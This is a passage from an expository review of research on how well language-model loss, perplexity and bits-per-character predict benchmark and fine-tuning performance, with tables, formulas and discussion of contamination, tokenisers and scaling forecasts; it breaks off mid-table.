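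*A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2025) extends the idea with a quantity called free energy, which is low when many parameter settings near a checkpoint also have a low loss. For $n$ training examples, free energy is roughly $n$ times the loss plus $\lambda \ln n$, where $\lambda$ measures the model's complexity near that checkpoint. Of two checkpoints with equal loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ should adapt better. In the paper's experiments, checkpoints with lower free energy transferred better. Larger learning rates (bigger steps in training), smaller batches and higher momentum all helped lower free energy.

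The main objection to Liu and colleagues' evidence is that their models reached the lowest possible loss, which they acknowledge is not currently feasible on real text. Du and colleagues defend their own result by pointing out that training of large language models usually stops well before that stage. Liu and colleagues also used artificial text, and for two of the three sources, the downstream sentences came from the same distribution as the training text. The experiments establish that models with equal loss can differ in how well they transfer, but they don't show how large the difference is in a typical language model.

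### Architecture and shape

The differences are much larger when the models have different architectures. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models with ten architectures on the same web text and with the same tokeniser. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the downstream tasks. The tasks came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and from SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. Their results include pairs with identical loss:

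| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| Transformer Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolution XL | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens its input as the text passes through the layers, and the convolutional model combines only nearby tokens. In both pairs the standard Transformer is far smaller but scores higher on every test. So the larger of two models with equal loss is not always better, although it was in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Tay and colleagues suggest that the convolutional model scores lower because SuperGLUE tasks often require comparing one piece of text with another, which a Transformer's attention can do directly and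 a convolution can't.

Across five sizes of the standard Transformer, loss fell from 2.47 to 1.49 nats, and all three scores rose with every drop in loss. But lower loss did not always mean higher scores within an architecture. The large version of ALBERT, a Transformer that reuses the same parameters in every layer, had a lower loss than the small version (2.20 nats compared with 2.36), yet its SQuAD score was 27.3, down from 77.1.

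Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Tay and others in which a deep, narrow Transformer did better on downstream tasks than a shallow, wide one with the same loss.

### When longer training makes fine-tuning worse

Every developer has to decide how long to train a model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a model trained on half as many tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

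All these checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, so the learning rate could have caused the effect. To rule that out, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With longer training, perplexity after adding noise therefore fell at first, because the original model was improving, then rose as the growing damage outweighed that improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

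They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra damage that noise can do after the network learns the feature, and the second is the benefit of learning it. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning another one makes the network perform worse with noise, even though it still improves the network without noise.

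A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but also limits how much the model learns. Even with the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, the longest-trained models ended up with higher perplexity on web text after four of the six tasks. On two of the six, they were also worse at the fine-tuning task itself.

The experiments didn't show the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, while the 1-billion-parameter model began to show the effect at about 2,500. If the onset depends on this ratio, which the experiments don't establish, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

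Liu and colleagues found that longer training moved models to flatter regions of the loss landscape, but Springer and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that it made models more sensitive to noise. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Liu and colleagues' models had nothing left to learn, while Springer and colleagues' were still acquiring features. Springer and colleagues also reduced the learning rate to zero, and in Liu and colleagues' theory, the drift towards flatter regions slows sharply as the learning rate falls.

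### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Developers often have several candidate models of the same size and can't fine-tune them all. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity would identify the best one. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the mixture of text and the learning rate. They then fine-tuned all 50 versions on three kinds of task and compared the models in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

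| Indicator | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score when prompted with five examples and retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

The percentages show how often each indicator correctly predicted which model was better. Guessing would be right half the time, and choosing the model with lower perplexity was right less often than that, so choosing the one with higher perplexity would have worked better.

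Differences in the mixture of training objectives explain much of this. Some models learned only to predict the next token, and others learned partly or entirely to restore missing spans of text. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, which gives models trained on that task an advantage, but restoring spans seems to have been better preparation for fine-tuning. The five models trained only on next-token prediction with the standard mixture of text scored about 70% to 71% on commonsense reasoning, and the five trained only on missing spans scored 70% to 75%.

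The learning rate probably contributed too. For every objective, the highest of the five learning rates gave a better commonsense score after fine-tuning than the lowest. For models trained only to predict missing spans, the highest rate also gave a clearly worse ordinary perplexity. This fits Munn and Wei's finding that larger learning rates help transfer, though Zeng and colleagues did not measure flatness or free energy.

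A classifier that combined five indicators correctly picked which model in a pair would perform better after fine-tuning about 75% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% for the pairs that differed most after fine-tuning and close to chance for those that differed least. Ordinary perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew, so near-ties don't explain its failure.

Luitel, Bekoju and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Predict Fine-Tuning Performance?*, reported a more striking mismatch for Nepali. They trained small models of about 24 million parameters using six tokenisers with vocabularies of 30,000, then fine-tuned them on four tasks, including classifying news articles and labelling parts of speech.

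| Tokeniser | Validation perplexity | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Morphemes, then byte pairs | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| Byte pairs | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Morphemes | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| Whole words | 97.1 | 0.83 |
| WordPiece | 116.3 | 0.78 |
| SentencePiece | 120.6 | 0.88 |

SentencePiece had the worst perplexity and the best task score, but the perplexities are per token, so they aren't comparable across tokenisers. The morpheme tokeniser, for example, marks every space with an asterisk, and these easily predicted asterisks make up 48% of its tokens.

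Luitel and colleagues give an example sentence that takes 10 tokens with SentencePiece and 42 with byte pairs. At each model's average loss, the sentence takes about 69 bits with SentencePiece and 107 with byte pairs. This rough correction for token count would make the SentencePiece model the better predictor. One sentence is too little evidence to be sure, but the experiment gives no reason to think that bits-per-character would have failed. The experiment is also confounded because the two morpheme-based models trained on a third as much text, and because every model's context was limited to 64 tokens, which cover far less text when the tokens are short.

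### Loss and flatness in a fine-tuning sweep

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured both the loss and the results after fine-tuning, whereas the experiments described so far measured the loss beforehand. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and they used datasets from four of those customers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, at many learning rates and batch sizes. Some runs updated all the parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Another language model graded the answers to 200 held-out examples per dataset, using criteria the customers had approved.

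When the model, dataset and method were fixed, runs with lower loss tended to give better answers. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. It was negative, as expected, in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and method. It was slightly positive (0.13) in the other two, but each had only eight runs, with very similar losses.

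These conditions made it easier to predict test results from the loss. The held-out text came from the same task as the test, and Baseten had produced the example answers by revising drafts until they passed the same kind of grading. A model that gave those answers a high probability was therefore likely to write answers that passed. The sweep also included poorly chosen learning rates, and ranking bad runs below good ones is easier than ranking the good ones against each other.

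Loss was much less useful for predicting performance across model families. When O'Neill and colleagues compared nine Qwen3 and Llama models before any fine-tuning, the correlation between loss and scores was only −0.35. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every dataset. But on some datasets, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size and gave worse answers. The two families' different tokenisers could explain part of this.

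O'Neill and colleagues also tested the flatness account, using an estimate of curvature that takes less computation than the Hessian. Across the nine original models, curvature and quality had a correlation of −0.90, but larger models were both flatter and better, and adjusting for size shrank the correlation to about −0.15. Among the fine-tuned runs, curvature predicted quality less well than loss did in every group, and for full fine-tuning of Llama, higher curvature went with higher quality, the opposite of what the account predicts. They concluded that measuring flatness as well as loss did not reliably help in choosing a learning rate and batch size.

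This doesn't directly refute Liu and colleagues, who compared how well models with equal loss transferred to other tasks. When O'Neill and colleagues looked only at pairs of runs with losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run gave better answers in 57% to 77% of pairs. Flatness was also a better guide than loss to abilities outside the fine-tuning task. In eight models trained with two different optimisers (the algorithms that update the parameters), scores on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, had a correlation of −0.71 with curvature and −0.36 with loss. This comparison is closer to Liu and colleagues' claim and supports it, though eight models are very few.

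### Which differences left the loss informative

Loss was a good guide to ability when the models differed in size or length of training and researchers tested them by prompting, without changing their parameters. It was also useful for comparing learning rates and batch sizes within one fine-tuning recipe. In those comparisons the models shared a training objective, a tokeniser and closely related architectures. Changing the architecture or the objective could make loss misleading, and changing the tokeniser made comparisons of loss per token meaningless.

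One possible reason is that similar models learn much the same things in the same order, so their loss mainly indicates how far along they are. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found such an order in more than 1,400 checkpoints. During training, the models' predictions first resembled simple word frequencies, then the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. This held for the Transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. But the researchers studied predictions of individual words, and Tay and colleagues' results show that models can predict text equally well and still respond very differently to fine-tuning.

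The testing method may matter as much as the differences between models. Xia et al. and Du et al. used prompts, whereas most of the counter-evidence comes from fine-tuning or from classifiers trained on a model's representations. In a single model, OLMo-1B, longer training kept improving results before fine-tuning but not after it. Loss measured before fine-tuning can't reflect damage that fine-tuning does later, so there is reason to measure it again afterwards, as Baseten did.

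Even with prompting, the expected link between perplexity and results can fail when models are trained on different collections of text, as it did in an experiment by Shin and others that Xia and colleagues cite. That experiment covered only four tasks and a few checkpoints, but models from different developers usually differ in their training data.

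## Comparisons across released models

Models from different developers usually differ in training data, tokeniser, size and architecture all at once. Controlled experiments show that some of these differences can make loss misleading, so a score on raw text may not rank such a mixed group reliably. Researchers test this by computing existing models' bits-per-character on recent text and correlating the results with scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This costs much less than training models for the purpose. However, researchers don't control how the models differ, so a high correlation shows that bits-per-character predicts benchmark scores within that group, but not why.

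### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared 31 base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and other developers. They tested models specialised in code or mathematics only on benchmarks in that field. They used a separate corpus for each of three areas: web pages for knowledge and commonsense, Python code from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. Every model had the same 1,900-token context.

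The researchers then fitted a straight line:

$$\text{score} \approx a - b \times \text{BPC}$$

A correlation of −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on the line. For the average over all areas, the correlation was −0.93 and the typical error (the root mean square distance from the line) was 3.1 percentage points. The results by benchmark were:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation | Typical error (points) |
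|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | **Average** | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| | TriviaQA | −0.951 | 2.2 |
| | NaturalQuestions | −0.925 | 2.3 |
| | ARC-Challenge | −0.913 | 2.3 |
| | MMLU | −0.890 | 2.1 |
| | HellaSwag | −0.881 | 1.6 |
| Coding | **Average** | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| | DS-1000 | −0.946 | 3.2 |
| | MBPP | −0.916 | 5.5 |
| | HumanEval | −0.903 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | **Average** | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| | SAT-Math | −0.933 | 4.4 |
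| | GSM8K | −0.922 | 6.8 |
| | MMLU-Math | −0.916 | 2.2 |
| | MATH | −0.899 | 3.3 |

An error of two or three points is small, because rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by that much. Huang and colleagues had expected single benchmarks to be too noisy for such a close fit.

A benchmark can have a high correlation and still have a large error. GSM8K has a stronger correlation than HellaSwag but an error four times as large, because its scores are more spread out. The models in the fit scored from 4% to 61% on GSM8K, while most scored between 75% and 85% on HellaSwag.

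Some models were far from the line. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and LLaMA 30B had nearly the same bits-per-character on code (0.316 and 0.321), but DeepSeek-Coder averaged 32.0% on the coding tests and LLaMA 21.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its coding models on private data resembling the tests, but they could not check.

They also chose only well-trained models, on the grounds that weaker ones give noisy results. This probably helped the straight line fit. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, so a group with many weak models would produce a flat stretch followed by a slope.

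### Matching the text to the task

The correlations became much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. Smaller mismatches also weakened them. MMLU draws on examinations and textbooks, and its correlation with bits-per-character was −0.930 on a small collection of textbooks, compared with −0.890 on web pages. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone.

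Which of two models predicts text better can depend on the kind of text, as one would expect if developers give their models different mixtures of training text. Llama 2 70B predicted web pages better than Qwen-72B (0.527 bits per character against 0.557), but Qwen-72B predicted code better (0.256 against 0.287). Llama 2 also scored slightly higher on the knowledge tests (63.1% against 61.7%), while Qwen scored much higher on the coding tests (44.7% against 30.4%). Ranking the models by either corpus alone would have predicted the wrong order on one of the two sets of tests.

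The comparison needs only a modest amount of text. Huang and colleagues varied the web corpus from 50,000 to 100 million characters, and the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million. When they drew three separate samples of 131 million characters, a model's score typically varied by 0.002 bits per character, which corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points on their fitted line for knowledge.

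The study tested only base models and assumed that a model acquires most of its ability before tuning. The correlations therefore don't directly cover the tuned chatbots most people use, whose scores also depend on how well the developer tuned them.

### Suspected training on the tests

Huang and colleagues left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they seemed to have seen some of the benchmark questions during training. To check for this, they averaged each model's loss on the 20% of tokens in each question to which it gave the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few surprising tokens, so an unusually low average suggests the model has seen the text before. The Qwen models had unusually low averages on the training questions of GSM8K and on both the training and test questions of MATH.

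Leaving out the three Qwen models strengthened the correlation in the published scores from about −0.89 to −0.953. The line fitted to the other 19 models predicts an average of about 44% for Qwen-72B, which scored 58%. The researchers' reason for excluding the Qwen models didn't depend on how far they were from the line. But someone choosing between models may not know which ones were trained on the tests, and could then rely only on the weaker correlation.

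The test format had a larger effect. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues showed each model the question without its four options, then took the option with the highest probability as the answer. Evaluators more often list the options in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues did so, the scores of the Qwen and Yi models rose by 15 to 23 points, while Falcon-7B's fell by 14. Across all 19 general-purpose models, the correlation computed from the published scores weakens from −0.89 to about −0.66.

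Huang and colleagues interpret the large gains as possible overfitting to multiple-choice questions. It may also be that some models learn to choose well from a list of options, and that this skill has little effect on how they predict web pages. Either way, bits-per-character was a much poorer guide to scores in the usual format.

### A line or a curve for code

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison on newer code models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were at fault, because all three benchmarks covered only Python and base models often write answers in a form that the marking software can't read.

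The researchers therefore built new corpora and a broader benchmark. Their public corpus has 17.2 million characters in nine languages (41% is Python), taken from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. Their private corpus came from internal code that three senior developers reviewed by hand. The benchmark, OmniCodeBench, combines nine existing tests of writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. To reduce formatting failures, the researchers briefly trained every model on about 5,000 examples laid out like the benchmark prompts. They stopped training each model once fewer than 1% of its answers on a programming test were empty. This cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

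On both corpora, bits-per-character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score:

$$\ln(\text{score}) \approx a - b \times \text{BPC}$$

On this curve, equal drops in bits-per-character multiply the score by the same factor, so a given drop adds more points for a strong model than for a weak one. The curve must flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.

The evidence favoring a curve over a straight line is fairly weak. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the line, but the curve's error is in units of the logarithm, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. They also suggest that Huang's group saw a straight line because it looked at only one end of the curve, but the 28 models in that earlier coding comparison had average scores from 8.5% to 52%. Taking logarithms of those scores gives a correlation of −0.94, the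 same as without logarithms, so the earlier data fit both shapes equally well.

Bits-per-character also tracked scores on single tasks less closely than the combined score. The fit was poor for SQL, a database language, which the researchers attribute to training data made up mostly of Python. McEval, a test in many programming languages, hardly fitted the curve. Some Qwen models scored below 10% on it because they kept writing meaningless text after their answers, and OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B only because of its results in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding score from its bits-per-character.

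### What a high correlation says about two similar models

Developers often have to choose between models of about the same size. A correlation near −1 across models of many sizes may not help them, as a made-up example shows:

| Model | Bits-per-character | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 0.70 | 42% |
| Small B | 0.69 | 38% |
| Medium A | 0.60 | 57% |
| Medium B | 0.59 | 53% |
| Large A | 0.50 | 72% |
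| Large B | 0.49 | 68% |

The correlation between bits-per-character and score is −0.98. But at every size, the model with the lower bits-per-character has the lower score, so someone who used bits-per-character to choose between two models of equal size would always choose the lower-scoring one.

The general reason is that a correlation depends on the spread of the models as well as on the accuracy of the line. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores that the line predicts, and $e$ its typical error. Then the size of the correlation is

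$$|r| = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

In Huang and colleagues' knowledge results, the standard deviation of the predicted scores, $s$, is 5.0 points and the error, $e$, is 1.9 points, which gives a correlation of 0.935. For a group of models with an $s$ of only 1 point, the same error would give a correlation of 0.47.

Their published scores show the effect in real models. Among the 19 general-purpose models, 170 pairs differ in bits-per-character on web pages, and the model with the lower value had the higher average on the knowledge tests in 152 of them (89%). Among the six largest models, this was true of only 7 of the 14 such pairs, no better than chance, and the correlation was −0.31. Those six models' averages all fell between 61.0% and 63.2%, so the differences may be mostly noise, which no measure could predict.

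Bits-per-character can be informative even among models of similar size. Among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, its correlation with scores on the knowledge tests was −0.81, although Mistral 7B accounts for much of it. On the coding tests, the correlation was −0.95 among the 11 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Some of them had trained mostly on code and others on very little, so their bits-per-character on code ranged widely, from 0.262 to 0.393. Here, bits-per-character was much more informative than size. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B has about a tenth as many parameters as LLaMA 65B, but it had lower bits-per-character (0.262 against 0.308) and a higher average score (46.6% against 26.8%).

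So the score can separate models that differ a lot in how well they predict the relevant text, whatever their size. When the gap is small, other differences between the models can outweigh it. The 50 equal-sized models that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned are an extreme case, because they also differed in their training objectives.

### The comparison repeated in 2026

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, similarly compared 80 base models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They collected 7,000 text samples in July 2026, in 14 categories that included fiction, news, scientific papers and code. Their measure, the compression rate, is the compressed text's size as a percentage of the original, so 6% means 0.48 bits per byte. Gemma 4 31B had the best average across the categories, at 6.00%, and SmolLM2-135M had the worst, at 11.15%.

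Models that compressed scientific papers and code better also tended to score higher on MMLU. The rank correlation was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783), and it was nearly as strong across all 14 categories (−0.871). Unlike Huang and colleagues' main test, this one used the letters A to D as the possible answers, so a strong relation is possible in that format too. But the models ranged from about 0.1 to 36 billion parameters, a much wider relative range than in the earlier study, and a wider range tends to raise the correlation.

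Tan and colleagues also fitted the compression rate to the number of parameters $P$, in billions:

$$\text{compression rate} \approx 3.200\,P^{-0.290} + 5.328$$

The curve falls from 8.5% at 1 billion parameters to 7.1% at 8 billion and accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression between models. Larger models also tend to do better on MMLU, so much of the correlation between compression and MMLU could come from size, which a developer knows without scoring any text. Tan and colleagues confirm that the relation holds for current models over a wide range. They do not report a correlation adjusted for size, so their study leaves open how well compression predicts MMLU scores among models of the same size.

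In a comparison of compression on different kinds of text, models that compressed scientific papers unusually well for their overall level also tended to compress code unusually well (a correlation of 0.838). Unusually good compression of code had almost no relation to unusually good compression of news (−0.015). This supports Huang and colleagues' advice to match the text to the task. *Information Capacity* (2025) likewise found that rankings of open models changed with the corpus, and especially with its language.

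The tokeniser also seems to matter more outside English. After adjusting for model size, Tan and colleagues found that longer tokens were associated with better compression of non-English encyclopedia articles (a correlation of −0.53). They found little or no relation for most kinds of English text.

These studies use models that researchers can run themselves, because scoring a text requires the probability of every token in it. Companies that offer models only through an online interface may not provide those probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another discussion, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained log probabilities from these two models after switching reasoning off. But they covered only the model's own output, and bits-per-character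 requires probabilities for text that someone else wrote. OpenAI's strongest models are therefore hard to include in these comparisons.

### Tokens that need distant context

A score averaged over a whole corpus may also miss an ability that affects only a few tokens. One example is the ability to use information from much earlier in a long document, since most words are easy to predict from their own sentence or paragraph.

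*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with LongEval, a test in which a model has to find a number in one line of a very long list. The expected answer is a full sentence, but a model can predict most of it from the wording of the question. Only the number requires finding the right line. In tests of two models with prompts of different lengths, perplexity on the number closely followed accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it.

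Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they needed another way to find the tokens that depend on distant context. They had a strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, predict each token twice, with all the preceding text and with only the last $K$ tokens, and took the difference:

$$\text{gain}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

With $K$ set to 4,096, they kept tokens with a gain above 2, meaning that the distant text made the token more than 7.4 times as probable. To remove tokens that are hard to predict even with all the context, they also required a log probability above −2 with the full text (a probability above about 13.5%). They checked the two criteria on LongEval, where the answers are known, and distinguished answer tokens from the others with 98.2% accuracy.

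LongPPL is a model's perplexity on these key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed it for a range of models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, then compared it with scores on three long-context benchmarks. They also tried a softer version that keeps every token but gives more weight to those with a larger gain.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
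| LongPPL, soft weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL, key tokens only | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Ordinary perplexity did not predict performance here, and on two of the benchmarks the models with higher perplexity did slightly better. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports had a gain above 2, so the remaining tokens dominated the average. Veličković and colleagues described the same dilution for copying, and here it occurs in ordinary documents.

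The contrast between ordinary perplexity and LongPPL may be exaggerated, because Fang and colleagues computed ordinary perplexity per token, which isn't comparable between models with different tokenisers. For LongPPL, they kept only the stretches of key text that two tokenisers had in common. Bits-per-byte would have been a fairer baseline, though it would still average over all the text. Which model selects the key tokens seems to matter less, because LongPPL's relation to performance stayed strong with either Mistral Large 2 or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

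They also tested the idea in training by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on long books, giving up to five times as much weight to tokens that distant context made easier to predict. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks, the score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. These tokens therefore seem to matter for long-context ability, but most clearly for looking up facts.

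*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all of its tests. This is compatible with the claim that few tokens need distant context, because the 40% figure includes improvements of any size, while Fang and colleagues counted only large ones.

LongPPL works less well on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways to write out step-by-step reasoning. LongPPL's rank correlation was 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning was short enough that distant context hardly mattered. Scoring only a few tokens also makes LongPPL noisier. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because LongPPL was sometimes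 extremely large on them.

Breaking the score down by position in the document is simpler and doesn't require choosing key tokens. Tan and colleagues did this for scientific papers. They compared RWKV7 7.2B, a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of the text, with the Transformer Qwen3-8B. RWKV7 compressed the second kilobyte of a paper better by 0.067 percentage points, but it compressed the text between 16 and 32 kilobytes worse by 0.367 points. An average over short samples would not have shown this change.

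### Whether the difference falls on the right words

Perplexity can also favour the correct sentence because of words other than the ones that make it correct. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One version of each prompt correctly labelled one sentence as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical, and a second version swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. A model passed if it gave the correctly labelled prompt the lower perplexity.

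The researchers then measured how much of the difference between the two prompts came from the words that distinguish the sentences, which they call pivotal tokens. They compared the perplexity of each token in the two prompts, added up the absolute differences, and calculated the pivotal tokens' share of the total, where 1 means they account for all of it.

Prins and colleagues tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, on whether a noun makes sense in its sentence, on ambiguity and on stereotypes. The pivotal tokens contributed more than other tokens in every task, but other tokens usually contributed too, sometimes including the full stop at the end of a sentence. The pivotal tokens' share had no clear relation to accuracy. Prins and colleagues conclude that models may pass such tests by relying on unintended cues.

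The choice of measure weakens that conclusion. The researchers used the perplexity of single tokens, $1/p$, rather than the loss, $-\ln p$, to make very improbable words stand out. This also magnifies small changes in the probability of rare words. Suppose a pronoun's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and that of an unusual name from 0.001 to 0.0005. The perplexity of the pronoun rises by 18 and that of the name by 1,000, so the pronoun accounts for less than 2% of the total increase in perplexity but 77% of the total increase in loss.

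The paper also reports a version of the share that subtracts the median for all tokens from the average for the pivotal tokens. On this measure, the pivotal tokens explained at most about half of the difference in the grammar, noun and stereotype tasks, and nearly all of it in some ambiguous sentences. But if a pair has two pivotal tokens that together explain the whole difference, their average is only one half, so the limit in those three tasks may come largely from the formula. A control test with nonsense words also peaked at about 0.6, although one real word should have explained nearly all of the difference.

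## Forecasts from small models to large ones

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers try out ideas on small models and estimate how well they would work at full size. Loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy because it falls smoothly as models grow, whereas small models may score at chance on a test until their loss falls below some threshold. Developers therefore often predict the large model's loss from a series of small training runs, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to existing models.

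### From compute to loss to accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three collections of text: C4 and RefinedWeb, which are filtered web pages, and RedPajama, which also includes code, books and other sources. They computed every model's loss on held-out text from C4. For the first step they fitted

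$$L = E + \big(a M^{\eta} + b M^{-\eta}\big)\, C^{-\eta}$$

where $C$ is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, about six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens) and $M$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants. For the second step they used an exponential curve:

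$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\, e^{-\gamma L} = \epsilon - k \cdot \text{PPL}^{-\gamma}$$

Here Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tests, and PPL is the perplexity. The constant $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a very poor model, and $k$ and $\gamma$ set how quickly errors fall as the loss decreases.

Such a curve might arise, for example, when a model has to produce an answer of $\ell$ tokens exactly and gives each correct token a probability of 1/PPL. It gets the whole answer right with probability $\text{PPL}^{-\ell}$, so its error rate is $1 - \text{PPL}^{-\ell}$. This is the same formula with $\epsilon$ and $k$ equal to 1 and $\gamma$ equal to $\ell$. Real tests are more varied, so Gadre and colleagues fitted all three constants to data.

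For models trained on RedPajama, the two fitted formulas are

$$L = 1.84 + \big(212\,M^{0.136} + 367\,M^{-0.136}\big)\,C^{-0.136}, \qquad \text{Err} = 0.857 - 2.21\,e^{-0.715 L}$$

A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens has 20 tokens per parameter and uses $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations of compute. The bracketed expression is about 563 and $C^{-0.136}$ is 0.0011, so the predicted loss is $1.84 + 0.62 = 2.46$ nats. Since $e^{-0.715 \times 2.46}$ is 0.172, the predicted error rate is $0.857 - 2.21 \times 0.172$, or about 48%. The same calculation for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens gives a loss of 2.80 nats and an error rate of 56%. So 24 times as much compute would lower the loss by 0.34 nats and the error rate by 8 percentage points.

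### How close the forecasts came

Gadre and colleagues forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's performance by fitting the second curve to six smaller models, which together used a twentieth as much compute. For RedPajama, the predicted average error rate was within 0.05% of the measured one, which is closer than the method can be expected to come. The predicted loss was off by 0.7%, or about 0.017 nats. That alone would shift the predicted error rate by about half a percentage point, so the mistakes in the two steps must have mostly cancelled out. Other forecasts of the average error rate were off by up to 3.6%, which is still only one or two percentage points.

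The second step needs at least one fairly large model. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, the RedPajama forecast was off by 10.6%.

Forecasts for single tests were much worse. The table gives the difference between the predicted and measured error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the measured rate:

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
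|---|---|---|---|---|---|
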